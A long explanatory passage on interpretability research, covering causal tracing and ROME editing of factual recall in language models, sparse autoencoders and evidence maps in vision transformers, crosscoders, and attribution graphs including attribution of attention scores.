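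Removing the output of ten early feed-forward sublayers at this position reduced the share by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for attention. This supports Meng and colleagues' finding that feed-forward sublayers are important, but early layers had a larger role here. The method is only approximate in early layers, because early tokens may not use the same format as the output.

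The last step is extraction. In 68.2 percent of the prompts, at least one attention sublayer wrote, at the last position, a vector whose highest-scoring word was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3 percent for feed-forward sublayers. At the token for the name, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word from one position to another.

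For the Space Needle, these results suggest the following sequence:

| step | position | depth |
|---|---|---|
| gather the name and add related facts | "le" | early to middle layers |
| pass on that the prompt asks for a city | from "is in the city of" to "of" | before the name matters most |
| extract "Seattle" | from "le" to "of" | middle to upper layers |

The steps overlap, and the experiments don't block every route. Information about the name could move to "is" in an early layer and from there to "of" in a later one, even if "of" can't attend to the name directly. Blocking several layers at once reduces how much information still passes directly between the blocked positions, but information can still travel through other words. The 60 percent loss is therefore good evidence that the direct route matters, but it doesn't measure everything the name contributes.

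### Selecting a fact or adding up clues

It is tempting to describe the last step as a question put to a memory, in which the relation selects one fact about the name. That would be joint computation, because the effect of the name would depend on the relation. But the model could also get the right answer by adding. Suppose the name raises the score of everything related to the tower by 3, and the relation raises the score of every city by 3:

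| possible answer | from the name | from the relation | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Paris | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1962, when the tower opened | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1889 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Seattle" gets the highest score even though neither the name nor the relation changes the effect of the other. Blocking either one would still make that answer less likely, as Geva and colleagues observed.

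Their extraction experiment comes closer to a test. Blocking attention to the name reduced the share of prompts with an extraction from 68.2 to 30.2 percent, and blocking attention to the other words reduced it to 31.5 percent. Even this pattern is compatible with addition, because taking only the highest-scoring word sets a threshold that can make a sum look like an interaction. "Seattle" might become the highest-scoring word in a sublayer's output only when both clues arrive, even if their effects simply add.

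To help settle whether the relation controls which facts attention extracts, one could ask the model for the city and opening year of both the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, and record the logit of "Seattle" at the last position after each sublayer. The contrast is the logit for the Space Needle's city, minus the logits for the Space Needle's opening year and the Eiffel Tower's city, plus the logit for the Eiffel Tower's opening year. In the additive example, this is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. If the relation does control extraction, the contrast should become positive in the layers where extraction happens. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Geva and colleagues report such a contrast.

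### Does the place of a fact predict where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the model's weights. They treated the second matrix W of a feed-forward sublayer as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k represents the Space Needle, and they searched for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". In the simplest case, with uncorrelated keys, the edited matrix is

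W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

This matrix returns v for the key k and does not change the result for any key at right angles to k. Their method, ROME, also adjusts for the correlations between real keys. On one set of test questions, ROME produced the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. They took its success as support for the idea that middle feed-forward sublayers store facts.

Hase and colleagues questioned whether tracing finds where a fact is stored. If it does, editing should work best in the layer it identifies. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several depths. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, success had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to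 zero.

| used to predict the success of an edit | variance explained |
|---|---|
| layer edited | 94.7% |
| tracing effect | 1.6% |
| both | 94.8% |

A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. ROME's average success was above 96 percent in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. The layer may predict success so well mainly because edits to the last one fail. But the ceiling can't be the entire explanation. When Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the layer explained less of the variance (58.5 percent on average across all conditions), yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

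The link was strongest when the model was edited to give the correct answer to a prompt with noise added to the name, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variance.

Hase and colleagues still see tracing as useful for answering a different question, namely which internal values carry information about the fact while the model processes the prompt. The residual stream accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

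This reply is convincing, and Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward sublayers could store any given fact. If so, edits should succeed in many layers. But then a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. Changing a weight in layer 6 can make the model output "Paris" even if it normally retrieves "Seattle" in layer 17, and the edit is even weaker evidence of where the model combined "Space" and "Needle".

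### From GPT-2 to newer models

The roles of the sublayers differ even between GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by much the same group as the original tracing experiments, found that attention had a strong effect in the earliest layers of GPT-J at the last token of the name. It suggests that attention there recognises the pieces of the name as one unit. But it concludes that attention isn't decisive for recalling the fact, because freezing attention made little difference, as in the original experiments. This test has the same weakness as before, since the other words of the name remain noisy.

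*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) criticises the freezing test for not suppressing attention enough, and instead blocks the output of each sublayer directly. In models based on Qwen, a more recent family, early attention sublayers contributed more to recall at the last token of the name than feed-forward sublayers did. The position identified in 2022 therefore seems to generalise better than the claim that feed-forward sublayers contribute most to recall there. It's less clear whether the Qwen models store facts differently or depend more on attention to assemble the name, because blocking attention would damage recall in either case.

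Vedang Lad and colleagues (2024) looked for stages of processing that aren't specific to recalling facts. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, they deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept most of their original predictions, and changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. They propose four stages: combining nearby tokens into larger units such as names, building up features of these units, turning those features into candidate predictions, and sharpening the final choice. These findings fit the early gathering of "Space Needle" and help explain why an edit can work in so many middle layers.

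Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Layers in the second half added much less to the residual stream than those in the first, and skipping them had a smaller effect on later computation. The researchers found no evidence that the models used more of their depth on questions that required combining more steps. A deeper model may therefore spread the same integration over more layers instead of combining more. If so, a layer's relative depth would be a better guide than its number to where the model combines information.

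Models that process images and text also have to combine image regions with words. Zhi Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied attention knockout to LLaVA-series models, which pass tokens from a vision transformer to a language model. In the lower layers, general information about the image moved to the words of the question. In the middle layers, information about the objects relevant to the question moved to those words too. In the higher layers, the combined information moved from the question to the last position.

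The order is similar to the one for the Space Needle, with information passing through the question's words along the way. But blocking attention to the patches that show an object may not remove all information about the object from the language model's input, because background tokens that act as registers may still carry it.

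## Features assigned to one layer and one position

Patching a whole token, as in the Space Needle experiments, shows that the token matters but not which part of its contents matters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that can separate those contents by rewriting the vector at one layer and one position as a sum of a few learned features. It suits a combination that the network being studied has already formed and stored in one token, such as the name "Space Needle" at "le". It can miss a combination that is spread over several positions, takes several layers to form, or arises in the attention weights.

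### How a sparse autoencoder works

Given a token's vector h, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W(h − c))

ĥ = Vz + d.

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and each column of V is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constant vectors c and d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ zₖ.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. The autoencoder has many more features than h has coordinates, so it can give separate features to things that share units in the network, like the cars and dogs in InceptionV1.

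The features describe what information a token contains but not how it got there. An autoencoder trained on the output of the exclusive-or network's feed-forward sublayer could learn a feature for "exactly one patch carries a mark". That feature would not show that the information came from two patches, or that attention had gathered it one step earlier.

An autoencoder can also create a combination that the network never computed. Suppose a token stores two bits, a and b, in separate coordinates. One feature per coordinate reconstructs the token perfectly, with a total strength of 2 when both bits are on. But three features can do it too:

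| feature | direction | strength when only a is on | strength when both are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a − b) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(b − a) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| √2·ReLU(a + b − 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 |

The total strength is 1.41 when both bits are on and no higher than before in the other cases, so the sparsity term favours this version. Its third feature responds only to the combination and has a two-by-two contrast of 1.41, even though the network only stored the two bits side by side. A probe with its own hidden layer can mislead in the same way. Such a feature shows that both parts have reached the token, but only a contrast measured in the network's own values can show that the network combined them.

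### Features far from their evidence

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. This assumes that a token still represents its own patch. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) show in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* how this assumption can fail in a CLIP vision transformer. They trained an autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet. One feature, "Despair", was most active on an empty stretch of background in a picture of spilled pills. Another, "Yawning animal", was active in several distant parts of the image. Attention can carry information from other patches to these positions, as it does with registers.

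To find the evidence behind a feature, Kim and colleagues compute its instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). The ordinary effective receptive field is an average over many inputs, but this one is a map for a single feature in a single image:

iERFₖ(I) = {(p, A(p | zₖ, I)) : p ∈ I},

where A(p | zₖ, I) is the part of the feature's strength zₖ that the method attributes to patch p of image I. The calculation starts at the feature and works backwards through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer, dividing the value at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. In the attention sublayers it uses a set of rules called AttnLRP, which preserve the total as it passes back along the attention connections.

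For convolutional networks, Kim and colleagues use a simpler rule. If a vector v is the sum of contributions vᵢ from different positions in the layer below, the share of position i is

(vᵢ · v) / ‖v‖².

The vectors (4, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, 1) from the ALTI example add up to (3, 2). Their shares by this rule are 1.08, −0.46 and 0.38, which add up to one. The negative share shows that the second vector works against the result, whereas ALTI sets that share to zero. The map for v is then the sum of the maps for the positions below, weighted by these shares. For transformers, the method sometimes reduces each patch's contributions to the length of a vector, which loses the sign, so a patch that suppresses a feature can look like one that supports it.

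The maps can help explain features that are unclear from their most active patches. A feature in layer 22 was most active at seemingly arbitrary places, but its maps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues call it "Three", though three examples can't show that it stays inactive when there are two or four objects. A class-token feature for green images has no patch of its own, but its map covered the green regions of the scene.

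*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, reports that the "Despair" feature responds only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. If so, its value depends on a combination of distant regions, but the map alone can't establish this. If the feature has a strength of 1 when both are visible and responds only to the pair, a method that treats the two parts alike and preserves the total attributes 0.5 to each. The map is identical if the feature simply adds 0.5 for the pills and 0.5 for the face. Measuring the feature with the pills, the face, both or neither covered would distinguish the two cases. The strength with both visible, minus the strengths with only the pills and only the face visible, plus the strength with neither visible, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

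Han and colleagues also checked the first 100 features in every layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match their evidence. Before layer 9, such features were rare and all belonged to the class token. They were most common in layer 22, at about 14 percent. With 100 features, the standard error of that figure is about 3.5 percentage points, and they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. The count measures whether a feature's evidence lies away from its most active patches, not whether the feature combines information from several patches. A feature that is active on a dog's nose but depends on the entire head would count as local if its evidence map centred on the nose. So the rise after layer 9 doesn't mean that patches only start to mix there.

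### Testing the maps

Kim and colleagues tested the maps by insertion. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original in order of importance and measured how quickly the feature recovered. The score is the area under this curve. As a small example, take a feature that needs both the pills and the face but is most active on the floor:

| order of insertion | strength after 1, 2 and 3 patches | average |
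|---|---|---|
| by activity: floor, pills, face | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| by evidence: pills, face, floor | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

Across CLIP's layers, ranking patches by the maps generally restored features faster than ranking them by activity. AttnLRP did best, followed closely by integrated gradients, which averages gradients as the input grows from zero to its full value. Han and colleagues found a modest improvement even for features that were active in the same places as their evidence.

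This is reasonable evidence that the maps find relevant patches, but ranking patches by activity is an easy baseline to beat, since activity doesn't measure what causes a feature. A mostly blank image is also unlike anything the network saw in training. Insertion tests whether some patches are enough to activate a feature, but it would take a deletion test to show whether the feature needs them. Kim and colleagues describe the maps as an attribution-based proxy and do not claim formal causal identification.

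They also tested the convolutional version on 752 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using the class score in place of a feature. One of their measures, fidelity, is the correlation between the total attribution of a set of masked pixels and the fall in the class score. Their best maps reached 0.206 in VGG-16 and 0.142 in ResNet-50, slightly above the best competing method, at 0.199 and 0.135. All four correlations are low. Interactions between regions could be one reason, because fidelity adds up the separate attributions of many pixels to predict the effect of masking them together.

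The features may also fail to capture the token. Kim and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with a clustering method when they built a graph of how features in one layer of ResNet-50 influence those in the next. In six of the eight layers, the autoencoder's reconstruction error was between 1.25 and 1.90 times the length of the original vector, which is worse than the error of 1 from replacing every vector with zeros. Clustering gave errors between 0.37 and 0.69, so they used it for the graph. These autoencoders may have trained badly, but a map of a feature's evidence is of little use for understanding a token that the features fail to describe.

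To check the graph, Kim and colleagues deleted features from the earlier layer one after another and measured how well the later layer still matched a chosen target feature. Integrated gradients identified the most influential features. When they inserted features instead, the match sometimes rose above its normal level before all the features were restored, because some of those not yet restored suppress the target. Deleting two features separately and together would give a two-by-two contrast between layers.

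### Features shared by several layers

A feature that persists in the residual stream appears in the autoencoder of every layer it passes through, as if it were a new feature each time. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, give an example. Two features are present throughout five layers. The feed-forward sublayers of the third and fourth layers together form a third feature from them, which remains in the fifth. Separate autoencoders would learn 13 features, two in each of the five layers and the new one in three. A crosscoder should ideally learn only three. It computes one set of strengths from all the layers at once,

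f = ReLU(Σₗ Wₗaₗ + b),

where aₗ is the vector in layer l, and then reconstructs every layer from f. Each feature has its own direction in each layer, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present there.

In an 18-layer language model, most features were strongest in one layer and weaker before and after it, often fading gradually. Their directions drifted from layer to layer, even where the features remained strong, so a method that looked for one fixed direction could lose track of them. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a feature could grow gradually because several layers form it together, or because one layer forms it and the next amplifies it. The layer where a feature is strongest may therefore come after the layer that formed it. The strength f can't show which layer formed the feature, because it uses all the layers, including those after the feature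 appeared.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the vectors before and after a single feed-forward sublayer, which reveals more about where a feature forms. Some features were present only before the sublayer, some both before and after, and some only after. The sublayer had apparently just computed this last group. One of these new features responded to words for uniqueness, and its strongest inputs were features for particular words such as "special" and "exceptional". Because a feed-forward sublayer works on one position at a time, this method can find where the network computes something from information that attention has already gathered, but not where attention gathered it.

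### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to trace how features influence each other. The transcoder replaces the model's feed-forward sublayers with features. Each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. With this replacement, an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence.

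To study one prompt, researchers add corrections for the remaining errors and hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed at that prompt's values. Before its threshold is applied, each feature's value is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's word vectors and the corrections. Drawing these contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph, which leads from the words of the prompt to the model's answer.

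Graphs built from cross-layer features are easier to follow than those built from separate features for each layer, with an average path of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But a feature's layer in the shorter graph is a less reliable guide to where the model does the computation. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the separate version had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The separate version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. The original model may do this too, but the shorter graph doesn't show it.

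Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features and measuring the effects in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature when the first was removed. The changes predicted by the graph's model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real changes after one layer, but the errors grew over later layers. In their case studies, they usually tried a change at several layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. These experiments can therefore support a claim that one feature influences another, but they are weak evidence about which layer the influence happens in.

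### How the network chose where to look

A graph built with fixed attention weights omits one way the network combines information from different positions. In the example at the beginning, a head copied b from patch 2, and patch 1 controlled how much it copied. The graph attributes the head's entire output to patch 2 and has no arrow from patch 1.

Ameisen and colleagues show that this can remove the most important step. They gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" in the answer came from "Sally" in the text, but not that the model attended to that name because the word before it was "Aunt".

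Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by attributing the attention scores themselves. Before the softmax, a head's score for two positions depends on a query vector from the position that receives information and a key vector from the position that supplies it. Written in terms of features, the score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ·zⱼ·(uᵢᵀMuⱼ) + terms for constants and reconstruction errors,

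where zᵢ and uᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the first position, zⱼ and uⱼ are those of a feature at the second, and M is a matrix that belongs to the head. If two features have strengths of 2 and 3 and the bracket is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either is absent, it adds nothing. Each pair's term is thus a joint computation over two positions, with a contrast of 3 in this example.

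For Aunt Sally, this revealed two steps. Some heads first copied "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", because features for first names there matched features for titles at the word before. Later, the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally", partly because features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched. When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts. This required changing 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads from adjusting their attention.

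Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not. They found no clear evidence that the model first retrieves the banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The comparison takes place in the attention scores. A sparse autoencoder applied to either word before the layer containing these heads would find features for the colour and the fruit, but none for the match.

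Attributing the scores doesn't fully explain attention. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word because the others scored low. In many models, the score also depends on positional information that isn't in the residual stream. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues could see that the model attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but reconstruction errors kept them from fully tracing how that feature arose. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few simpler components that people can interpret.

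### Met at layer 5, decodable at layer 8

Different methods can point to different layers, even in a network whose steps we know exactly. For example, a 12-layer vision transformer might have to decide whether exactly one of two patches carries a mark. Again, the bits a and b record whether each patch carries a mark, and x is their exclusive-or.

| layer | step | result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | attention copies a and b to a background token | the parts meet |
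| 6 | the background token's feed-forward sublayer computes x | the network forms the combination |
| 8 | attention copies x to the class token | x first becomes decodable there |
| 9 | the class token's feed-forward sublayer enlarges x from 1 to 4 | x is easiest to read there |
| 11 | the class token's feed-forward sublayer turns x into a class score | x affects the output |

A researcher who trains probes only on the class token would find x at layer 8. A sparse autoencoder might give x a clear feature only at layer 9, where x is large enough to justify its own feature. Both methods would miss the combination in layers 5 and 6, because it is at another position in those layers.

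Patching gives yet another result. Replacing the background token with one from another image changes the network's answer after layers 5, 6 and 7, but not after layer 8, when the class token already has its copy of x. Replacing x in the class token changes the answer after layers 8, 9 and 10 but no longer does after layer 11, although x remains readable to the end.

The two-by-two contrast identifies layer 6 if the researcher measures it at the background token. There, a and b have contrasts of zero after layer 5, and x appears after layer 6 with a contrast of −2. A researcher who measures only at the class token finds the first non-zero contrast at layer 8. An evidence map of the class-token feature could show that the evidence came from the two patches, but not that it passed through the background token.

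### When naming a layer is useful

Naming a layer is most useful when it predicts what will happen if someone changes the network there. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues for features on these grounds, pointing out that researchers can suppress or strengthen a feature in a vision transformer and observe the effect on the model's behaviour, instead of only noting when the feature is active.

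There is also evidence that features from a single layer are better for this than single units. In *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues collected 15,720 responses from 560 people about features and units in ResNet-50. Each person saw nine images that strongly activated a feature or unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. People chose correctly more often with features than with units, especially in the deepest layers. Removing a feature also lowered the class logit more than removing a unit did, perhaps partly because a feature's direction covers many units, so removing it can change more of the layer's activity.

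What activates a unit can differ from its effect on the output, and a claim about how the network uses the unit has to rest on that effect. In the ResNet-50 experiments of Melander and colleagues, a very active unit could lower the score of the winning class. When they kept only the channels selected for "black widow", the network classified little else correctly. Across many classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to disable a class when they chose them by contribution instead of by activity. The layer is therefore a good place to control the classification, though the network may have combined the spider's parts earlier. Conversely, in the editing experiments on GPT-J, the layers that carried a fact did not predict where an edit would work best.

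A claim that holds for the tested images may fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues note that a low reconstruction error shows only that an autoencoder's features describe the training data compactly, not that they are the only correct set. A verbal label that predicts when a feature is active gives little evidence about the feature's causal role, and such labels can score well even on random structure. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which quantity they want to estimate, which changes they allow and which other explanations would account for the same results.

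Testing a claim such as "this network combines the pills and the face in layer 20" would require measuring the contrast before and after layer 20, both at the position where the feature is most active and at others. The test should use different images from those used to choose the layer, and should cover the objects in more than one way. A claim about this type of network in general would also require testing several separately trained networks.

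If every picture with spilled pills also contains a frowning face, no analysis of those pictures can separate a feature for the pills from a feature for the pair, however many pictures there are. To tell the two apart, someone has to make a picture with the pills but not the face. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.
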